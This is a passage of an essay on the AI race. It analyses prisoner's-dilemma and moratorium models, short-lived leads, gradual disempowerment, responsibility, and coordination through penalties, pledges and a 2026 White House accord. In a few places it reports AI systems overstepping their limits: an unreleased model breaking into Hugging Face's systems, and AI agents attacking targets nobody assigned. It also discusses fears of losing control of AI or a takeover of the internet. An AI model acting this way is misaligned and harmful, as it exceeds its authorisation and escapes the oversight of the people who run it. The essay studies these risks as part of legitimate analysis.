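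OpenAI provided a small test of this pattern in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, and suspended a significant number of research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring used about 20 per cent extra computing power. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

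OpenAI evidently withstood the slowdown, since within a month it had more demand for Astra than it could serve. So a leading developer can slow part of its work for a few weeks without ruin. We can infer little from this about a stop of a year or more, during which rivals could release better models. Siddiqui reports that Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, so he seems to have wanted them to join any longer slowdown.

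### The strongest case for inevitability

The high returns to AI can make it seem that nobody could stop it, even jointly. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, argued for this view in a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written". The essay argues that inventors discover technologies more than they choose them, and that once the necessary earlier steps exist, somebody takes the next one. For example, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886. When the Spanish reached Mexico in the sixteenth century, they found cities, markets and intensive farming that had developed without help from Europe.

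The economic part of the argument is that an AI system that can do a whole job will eventually be worth more to an employer than one that only helps a worker do it. Firms that use such systems will outcompete firms that don't, and countries that forbid them will fall behind. If so, a developer can refuse to take part but can't prevent the full automation of jobs.

This position is stronger than the claim that AI progress is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it would hold even if nobody believed it. It is also largely right about unilateral control. If two people make the same discovery in the same year, the discovery didn't depend on either of them in particular.

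Hall and Héroult's independent invention of the same aluminum process doesn't show that the invention was inevitable. Both had newly cheap electricity and a market for the metal, and no rule stopped either of them. Their coincidence is evidence about what happens when inventors face the same incentives and nobody changes those incentives. A list of discoveries made twice also leaves out everything that people could have made and didn't.

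Mechanize's evidence also doesn't establish when a technology will arrive. Mexico's first cities appeared thousands of years after those of Mesopotamia. If researchers need another ten years to learn how to control very capable AI, it matters a great deal whether that AI arrives in five years or fifteen, even if its arrival is certain. A defender of the inevitability view could answer that ancient Mexico had no nearby competitor, whereas an AI developer that stops has several only months behind. That is a fair reply, but it holds only if those competitors continue, which depends on what they would gain by doing so.

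### Whether the payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) carefully sets out the view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. A revised text from November 2026 lists five conditions for what it calls a structural tragedy: (1) there are several independent actors, (2) each actor's choices harm the others, (3) each does better by going fast whatever the others do, (4) all would do better if none went fast, and (5) nobody can easily enforce restraint. Conditions 3 and 4 are enough to guarantee the bad result in a single round.

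It is fairly easy to see that AI has many developers, that their choices affect other people, and that enforcement is hard. The payoffs are much harder to establish, since nobody knows what a state would gain by building a very powerful AI first, or lose by coming second. Dasdan therefore claims only that AI development has this structure if the payoff conditions hold.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the payoffs that supporters of a race have in mind. In those payoffs, two states get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The paper lowers the 2 to 1 because a race makes it more likely that AI escapes human control, that somebody misuses it, or that a frightened rival starts a war, all of which would hurt the winner too. It lowers the 4 to 3 because a state that gets ahead may still fail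 to dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 (originally 4) | 1 (originally 2) |

Racing is no longer better in every case, but it is never worse. A state that had the slightest doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, and they rely on a further premise, that a rival is less likely to race if you don't. Suppose the rival holds back with probability *a* if you hold back and *b* if you race. Holding back then pays more when

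3*a* > 1 + 2*b*

If *b* is 20 per cent, *a* has to be above about 47 per cent for holding back to be the better choice, so your restraint would have to more than double the chance that the rival holds back. If the rival ignores what you do, *a* equals *b* and holding back is never the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no real rival is. A supporter of racing could reply that racing can still be the better choice when the rival is merely hard to influence.

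They also mention that a race could end in something much worse than losing to the other side, such as human extinction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Dung also worked on, builds its model around that possibility. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, or to pause in order to make it safe. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, while a winner that paused has none. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than 1.

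Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and there is little technological uncertainty. A state that races while the other pauses then wins about 82 per cent of the time. The model's formulas give each state these expected payoffs.

| Cost of losing control (*C*) | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Both race | Pause while rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
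| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When *C* is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When it is 5, they are in a coordination game, because each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. When it is 10, each would pause even if the other raced. The game changes at about 1.6 and 8.9. Two governments facing the same technology and the same rival could therefore be in different games only because they disagree about how bad losing control would be.

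When one state leads, the state behind has more reason to take risks, like the weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's scale and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races.

The assumption that most favours a moratorium is that pausing removes the danger completely. Both states still have an even chance of a safe victory after they pause, which presumes that researchers will use the time to solve the problem of control. If they might not, a pause is worth less. Both states also have the same *C* in the model. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will race against one that doesn't, and Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief for later work. They point to growing concern among experts and the public as a sign that perceived costs are rising, but we can't infer from public concern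 what value the leaders of two rival states would put on *C*.

### What a lead is worth

The winner's advantage may also be smaller than people assume. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that competition between the United States and China has no finish line and that a lead in AI doesn't last. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, but kept its methods secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) similarly reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

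If they are right, *W* is small. In the moratorium model, with *W* at 0.3 and the other settings unchanged, two equal states would both keep to a joint pause however little harm they expected from losing control. Either would pause alone once *C* passed about 2.

Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced machines for printing chips, because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill, which are harder to copy than an idea. They think the best argument for a lasting lead in AI is that a developer whose AI improved itself might pull away from everyone else, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the possibility more seriously, and note that AI coding agents already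 play a crucial part in AI engineering. But they still advise the United States not to provoke a race, because the faster AI improves, the more likely it is that no state will control the result.

The argument about short-lived leads works much better for countries than for companies. A country whose companies came second would still have good AI to use, but a company that falls behind could be ruined. Arbel and Tokson cite the view that customers increasingly treat AI models as interchangeable and switch between them for cost or convenience. In such a market, the leader earns little from being ahead, but a company that stops improving can lose its customers very quickly.

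If followers make much of their progress by copying, however, a leader that slowed down would slow them too. A lone leader would then have more influence over the trend than it might think. But several developers now work near the frontier, so if one slowed down, followers could copy the others. The influence therefore probably belongs to the group rather than to any one developer.

### Racing without a reason to race

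In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2026) accepts that many people are building AI very fast, but denies that this makes speed the best strategy, even for the selfish, since people can compete fiercely at something that wins them no prize. Grace compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

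The distinction matters because people cite the race to justify putting others at great risk and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both conclusions require that the incentives really reward speed. If rivals are only mistaken about their interests, someone might persuade them of that, but persuasion would be useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

Grace's argument depends on the danger to the developer itself being large enough to outweigh the reward. It won't persuade a developer who thinks its own system is probably safe, or one who thinks the danger is the same whether or not it joins in. The second belief is usually an exaggeration. Suppose that each developer's system has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Four systems together carry a risk of about 34 per cent, and a fifth raises it to about 41 per cent. The fifth developer adds less risk than the first,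 but still nearly seven percentage points. It would add none only if, whenever its system caused a disaster, one of the others would have caused one anyway.

A harder problem for Grace's view is that a rival's mistake can hurt a company as much as the rival's good judgement. If other companies race for bad reasons and release better products, a company that holds back still loses its customers. The manager who bought machines out of fear of competitors was in this position, and learning that the competitors were wrong would have done little to ease that fear.

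States may be creating the same kind of pressure for each other. Arbel and Tokson point out that each country's investment looks to the other like evidence of a race, so believing there is a race can start one. The American government called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Critics of a moratorium cite the Chinese company Alibaba, which announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, but this is a company's plan rather than a government decision. American officials may be responding to a Chinese effort that is smaller than they think or has different aims.

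A company that left frontier development for long would probably be harmed, because its customers can switch to competitors and it took on some of its debt expecting to grow. For a state, much of the expected harm rests on a prediction about what a rival would do with a lead that nobody has yet had. That prediction could be correct, but governments are acting on it without having tested it, and the more they act on it, the harder it becomes to test.

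### The dispute over cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. On 5 December the two companies announced in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings, but did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

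The two companies' separate findings support Goldwasser. If one had stopped a year earlier, the other might well have found weaknesses anyway. But the two are unrepresentative of the world's researchers. Both are American companies with some of the most capable models, and one government could approach them both. If both had paused, that would have been a small case of joint control, and it might have delayed the next discovery even if it couldn't prevent it.

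Delay is useful here because it gives organisations time to switch to the newer US standards, which the companies say the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies have moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Banks and governments can use each month before someone else finds the weaknesses to replace what is vulnerable. "Others will find it anyway" is therefore a poor argument against a pause of a few months.

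It's a better argument against a long pause. A foreign intelligence service looking for the same weaknesses would not stop just because two American companies had, and it would not announce what it found. Researchers who keep looking may also discover more weaknesses in time to warn people. The announcement itself complicates both positions, because every capable rival learns from it that there is something to find, much as DeepSeek learned from the release of o1 which approach was worth trying.

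## What does the argument imply for structural AI risk?

When OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, no AI system had malfunctioned and nobody was trying to commit a crime, but the discovery may still have made the internet less safe for a time. This danger doesn't fit well into either of the categories that people who study AI risk have usually used: accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm.

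### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed adding a structural perspective to those of misuse and accident. A structural risk arises from the incentives and relations among actors, and not only from one actor's malice or one system's failure. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as their builders intended, but armies planned to move their troops on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause a general war even though many governments thought they were defending themselves. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed.

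Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident, and misuse might not happen if the attacker lost interest. A risk is structural to the extent that it would stay about as large no matter which single actor changed course, which is close to saying that nobody can control it alone.

AI can create structural risks by changing people's situation. If it helped a state find its rival's hidden missile submarines, the rival might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first in a crisis, even if AI played no part in the fighting. People's situation can also affect how they build AI. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the woman early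 enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes, so the categories overlap. An engineer who left the brake on would probably have saved that pedestrian. But other companies were under similar pressure, and one engineer's caution would have done little to reduce shortcuts across the industry. The test gives different results for a single crash and for the rate of crashes. It also depends on who counts as an actor, since a regulator with power over all the companies could have required working brakes alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no such authority exists among states.

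### When everyone understands the problem

The argument implies that a harmful trend no single actor controls can continue even if every participant understands it, dislikes it and acts competently. In the ten-firm prisoner's dilemma, the directors would learn nothing new from another warning, and more capable directors would only see sooner that their own firm does better by going fast.

This limits the benefits of technical alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Suppose each director has a perfectly honest and obedient AI adviser. If the ten firms are in a coordination game, the advisers could help a lot by quickly confirming that everyone was ready to slow down. In the prisoner's dilemma, each adviser would have to tell its director to go fast. The advisers could also draft an agreement and watch for violations, but the firms would still need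 a way to punish violators.

The argument shows only that such a situation is possible. In real cases people are usually mistaken about something. The Uber engineers, for example, presumably didn't expect anyone to die. Checking for mistakes before blaming the structure is worthwhile, since correcting one is often easier than changing everybody's incentives.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that people could lose their influence even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system sought power. Stories about losing control of AI usually involve a sudden takeover by a power-seeking system instead.

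On this account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs staff and paying customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who will obey orders. People can easily overlook how much this need matters because no large society has ever been without it.

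AI systems might then do most of this work better and more cheaply than people. A company that kept its human staff would have higher costs than its rivals, and an army that waited for human decisions might react too slowly. Both would have a reason to replace people, even without any hostility toward them.

Once an institution needs people less, it loses less by neglecting them. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies can keep that revenue even if its citizens are sick, badly educated or angry. It may also have less to fear from them if machines do the work of the police. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as keeping people on a website longer than they would like, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.

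People may be unable to use their influence in one area to protect their position in another. If voters tried to tax the AI companies and share out the money, for example, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and that friendlier laws would make them richer still. Culture could shift the same way if AI systems produced most of what people read and watched. They call the possible result an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version they published at a machine-learning conference that July. They think it could even end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes resources that other uses would compete for.

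The best historical comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other natural resources and so depend less on taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over long periods, found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes doesn't necessarily stop serving them, at least where strong institutions came first. But even oil states need people to staff their ministries and armies, so they are an incomplete guide to a state that needs hardly anyone.

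### Unused control and shrinking control

People may have joint control but be unable to coordinate to use it. This failure is easy to confuse with a second one, in which their joint control shrinks until acting together would no longer be enough.

A strike illustrates the difference. Suppose a government gets a share *a* of its income from people's work and the rest from machines. The citizens want a concession that would cost the government a share *c* of its income. If a fraction *p* of them stop working, the government loses *ap*, so it does better to give in when

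*p* > *c*/*a*

If the concession costs 10 per cent of the government's income, the strike has to be this large:

| Share of income from people's work | Share of people who have to strike |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 12% | 83% |
| 8% | Even a strike by everyone fails |

In the top row, the citizens need only about one person in six to strike. If they still don't strike because nobody wants to go first, they have joint control and are not using it. A union or a public pledge might be enough to help them. In the bottom row, they have lost this form of control, and better organisation won't bring it back. They would need another source of influence, such as votes that the government has to respect or ownership of the machines.

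Suppose the share that comes from people's work starts at 60 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. After ten years, nearly half the citizens would have to strike to succeed, and after about seventeen, even a strike by all of them would fail. A strike is therefore easiest to win at the start, when citizens have the fewest grievances.

Consistent with this distinction, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing both their influence over important decisions and every realistic means of regaining it. People could still hold formal authority after losing both, as they would if a parliament went on passing laws that it could no longer enforce or revise.

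When people don't use the control they have over a trend, that control can shrink. If companies can't agree to slow down, each replaces workers with AI because its rivals do, and every replacement reduces what people could later achieve by refusing to work. A failure to coordinate that lasted only a few years could therefore do permanent harm, even if everyone later became willing to cooperate.

Some links in this chain have better support than others. Employers have often adopted labour-saving machines under competitive pressure, and AI developers' own safety policies suggest they fear falling behind. The claim that AI will replace people in nearly every role, including governing and policing, is still a forecast. The claim that institutions neglect people they don't need rests largely on the disputed comparison with oil states. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state might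 reinforce one another, but this is mostly conjecture, since a loss in one area could also provoke people to defend themselves in another. The claim that these losses would be irreversible has the least evidence. Many dictatorships have fallen, but often because soldiers refused to fire or workers stopped work, so we can't assume people would recover their influence in the same way if nobody needed human soldiers or workers.

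*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational" disempowerment in people's real use of AI assistants, which it distinguishes from the structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Someone may rely too heavily on a chatbot for personal decisions while the economy needs their work as much as ever. The paper also predicts that people will compete first with teams of people and AI assistants, and only later with AI systems working alone. If so, the early stages of structural disempowerment may look more like some workers replacing others than like machines replacing people.

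### Would owners keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. Wages may disappear, but people will still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they do earn wages, competition may keep those wages very low, and governments can tax them. The author therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands, and guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

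This is a strong objection to the claim that *humanity* would lose control. It is much less reassuring to anyone who owns little, because the citizens in the strike example would lose their influence whether the machines belonged to a hundred people or to nobody. Ownership does affect who could still act, since the author argues that a few dozen people running the leading states and companies could coordinate fairly easily, especially with truthful AI advisers and repeated dealings with one another. The laboratory experiments on coordination give this some support, since pairs did far better than large groups. But the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows that small numbers don't guarantee cooperation.

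Owning something also doesn't mean controlling it. Most shareholders know little about what their companies do from day to day. A chief executive who discovers a harmful practice can end it in one company, but may lose business to rivals that keep it. The notes describe a scenario in which this problem becomes serious. About twenty frontier developers and several hostile blocs compete, and companies gain by using slightly misaligned AI systems. People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. The author found this version more convincing than expected, but it depends on AI staying slightly misaligned for years. The author suspects that capable AI systems would instead either help finish the work on alignment or prove dangerous in a more obvious way.

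The notes also include a defense of handing decisions to AI, on the grounds that people are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned systems might decide better. Kulveit and colleagues tend to treat this as a loss, but it seems to be one only if people can't take the decisions back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate hasn't lost control of their life if they can refuse the next operation.

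Finally, the author suggests leaving much of this work until later, because a gradual danger gives people time to understand it and more incentive to respond as it gets worse. This reasoning holds if people keep the means to respond. In the strike example, they lose those means as their incentive grows, so waiting is safe only if somebody can tell how fast the means are shrinking.

### Would competition protect people?

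The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, calls the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind but is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He also points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely exploit people this way because their members don't collude. AI systems in China and America seem unlikely to collude either. People were already copying DeepSeek's model cheaply, so Cowen expects many owners of AI to keep one another in check.

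The point about collusion largely fails to answer Kulveit and colleagues, because the mechanism they describe is competition between actors who don't coordinate. Cowen's point about decentralisation is a stronger reply. If many companies compete to sell AI, customers get it cheaply, and a small business or a citizens' group may be able to do what once took a large staff. But competition mainly benefits people who have something to offer in return, such as money to spend or labour that companies need. People who had lost their wages would depend on property, public payments or the vote, and the dispute is about how secure those would be.

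Cowen's question about whether humans were ever in control is partly about joint control. No individual steers an economy, but workers and voters acting together have often forced governments and employers to change. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a related doubt, that the paper may overestimate how well institutions serve people now. If institutions already serve people badly, people have less to lose. A society whose members struggle to recognise problems and agree on solutions would also be less able to stop the decline.

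### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, citizens watch their influence disappear and hardly react. Jedlička considers this technological determinism and finds it implausible. Workers have resisted new machines before: English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the United States, China and the European Union, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

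Expectations matter in this criticism too, because if enough people come to believe that AI will make them powerless, they may strike, riot or vote for strict laws well before AI could do so. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for such a break, caused by the anticipation of very powerful AI. The forecast of disempowerment would then help prevent it, and the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria hope their forecast will work the same way.

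The criticism is fair about missing feedback, but resistance doesn't always work. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. One of his examples, the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, did win limits on how studios could use AI after 148 days, but the studios still needed writers. If resistance gets much of its strength from people's work, as it did there, Jedlička could be right about the next few years and Kulveit and colleagues about a later period. It would help to know whether strikes and protests win less in industries where AI has already taken over more of the work.

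### Does structure excuse the people who build AI?

People can still be to blame for a structural risk. David Krueger, an AI researcher who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in the blog post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most of the danger of human extinction from AI is structural, as with climate change. Krueger objects that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable when developers should have known better, and that "misuse" suggests a villain. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, Krueger writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

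Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the words can have the opposite effect. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful. Both words can mislead in these ways, and neither determines who is responsible. That depends on what people knew and what else they could have done.

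Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought officials could be personally responsible for their own contributions, though ignorance or compulsion might excuse them. He rejected blaming only the person at the top or only the group as a whole.

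Many people's decisions contributed to the Uber crash. Engineers disabled the automatic emergency braking, managers set the priorities, and a few months earlier the company had cut the crew in each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver may well have deserved some blame, but others at Uber might have too.

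An actor can try to excuse itself by saying that its share of the harm is tiny. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. Later they develop scruples, and each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet they all still go hungry. The bandits have divided up the harm without reducing it, and that hardly seems to make them innocent.

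AI developers often say that somebody else would do the work if they didn't. Bernard Williams discussed this excuse in 1973 with the story of George, a chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Someone who judges acts only by their results may conclude that George should accept and work slowly. Williams objected that this ignores George's special responsibility for what he himself does. A safety-minded researcher who joins a frontier developer faces much the same choice, and philosophers still disagree about it.

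The excuse covers little, whichever side of that disagreement is right. A company that can't stop a trend has no duty to stop it alone, and it may be excused for staying if leaving would ruin it. But it still has choices whose effects its rivals don't cancel. Uber could have kept a second person in the car without giving up on self-driving vehicles. A developer can take the precautions it can sustain, report dangerous results honestly, and refrain from lobbying against a rule that would bind its competitors too. If it claims that competition forced it to drop a particular precaution, it should be able to show that it couldn't have sustained that precaution.

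People with more influence over the group bear more responsibility. The head of a leading developer can call the heads of its main rivals, and a government can summon all of them, while a junior engineer may be able to do little more than object or resign. None of them can be sure that joint action will succeed, but they can still have a duty to try to organise it. If people's joint control is shrinking, this duty is more urgent than the present harm alone would make it, because workers can put pressure on an employer by refusing to work only while the employer still needs them.

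## What would a coordinated AI slowdown have to change?

Someone who accepts a duty to organise joint action still has to work out what would make the others keep to it. That depends on why they are developing AI so quickly. Some developers might gladly slow down if they expected their rivals to do the same. Others would use their rivals' restraint to get ahead, and a developer with large loans might want to slow down but be unable to afford it.

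If the only obstacle is that each firm expects the others not to slow down, a conditional pledge can remove it. In the coordination version of the ten-firm game, each firm could publicly promise to slow down on 1 January if at least six others make the same promise. No firm would then have to slow down alone. The Montreal Protocol had a similar condition, taking effect only once enough countries had ratified it.

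The same pledge fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where a firm would sign and then go fast even if it trusted its rivals to keep their word. Somebody has to check what each firm does and penalize cheating by more than the firm gains from it.

An agreement costs more once companies have invested, so its price depends heavily on timing. The power company with a plant to pay off made 10 a year by running it and would lose 40 a year by closing it, so an order to close would leave it 50 a year worse off. An order issued before it built the plant would have cost it only the 10 a year it hoped to make. A government that wants to limit the size of training runs would do better to announce the limit before developers sign contracts for data centres. It would also owe developers less for a limit on training than for a complete closure, because the chips could still run existing models. Even so, voters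 might not accept payments to some of the world's richest companies.

### Penalties and detection

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that breaks an agreement gains 5 whatever the others do. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d* and make it pay a penalty *F*. A firm that cares only about its average payoff will keep its word when

*dF* ≥ 5

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters |
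|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 10% | 50 |

A lone cheat earns 23. If a regulator could take all of that but nothing more, it would have to catch at least 5/23 of cheats, or about 22 per cent.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse an honest firm with probability *q*, the condition becomes

(*d* − *q*)*F* ≥ 5

With *d* at 50 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent, the penalty has to rise from 10 to 12.5, and each honest firm can expect to lose 1.25 a round. If the evidence were so poor that inspectors accused honest and dishonest firms equally often, no penalty would deter cheating.

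These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows what an AI developer would gain by cheating. If a developer believed that a few months' lead would win it the whole market, a fine might not deter it. The penalty would then have to remove that gain, for example by barring the company from selling the model or cutting off its supply of chips.

### When only some firms agree

An agreement can benefit its members even if some firms stay out.

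| Firms slowing together | Each slow firm gets | Each fast firm gets | A member that breaks away gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 17 |
| 10 | 18 | – | 23 |

When all ten firms go fast, each gets 5. If only two or three slow down together, each of them gets less than that. If four slow down, each gets slightly more than 5, but is still tempted to break away because it would get 11 if the other three stayed slow.

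The four might stay together because their agreement is so fragile. If one leaves, it gets 11 in the first round, but the other three get only 4 each, so they have reason to leave too. If they do, the first to leave gets 5 in each later round instead of the 6 it got before. Staying is better if a firm values each round at least five-sixths as much as the one before, or about 83 per cent. For an agreement among all ten, the figure was 28 per cent.

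A fifth member has less reason to stay, because it gets 8 inside the group and 13 outside, and the other four would rather carry on without it than give up. Fear of collapse may therefore hold together a small group that achieves little, but a larger group needs penalties or some disadvantage to staying out, such as the trade ban in the ozone treaty. In frontier AI, four developers might make up most of the field, so outsiders could matter less than in this example.

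### From a letter to a White House accord

The first large public step in 2026 came in July, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI development carried out by AI systems themselves. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

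The letter committed nobody to slow down, but it was valuable because it helped people learn where others stood. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination, and he wanted developers to start designing the means of coordination voluntarily. A group in a coordination game lacks such common knowledge. But the people who added comments were speaking for themselves, and even a chief scientist usually can't commit an employer.

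In September Anthropic's chief executive offered a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown a large group of AI agents cooperating against targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. The plan had three steps:

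1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

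Anthropic committed to the first step alone and called on governments to require the other companies to take it too. Evaluators have to come early because nobody can enforce a limit without knowing what developers are doing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. A company that broke such a promise would damage its reputation, and American regulators might accuse it of misleading the public, but its rivals could not force it to readmit the evaluators.

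Rivals responded warmly. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, while Elon Musk and other leaders agreed that development needed to slow down. These were statements of intent, with no date, limit or penalty. They are some evidence that the companies are in a coordination game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by encouraging its rivals to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for very large public share offerings, which gave them a reason to keep growing. OpenAI said it would hold off on its offering that year while it continued its safety work, which was a somewhat more credible signal than a social media post.

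On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
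- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

None of these layers limits how fast a company develops its models. The accord created no new regulatory requirements either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

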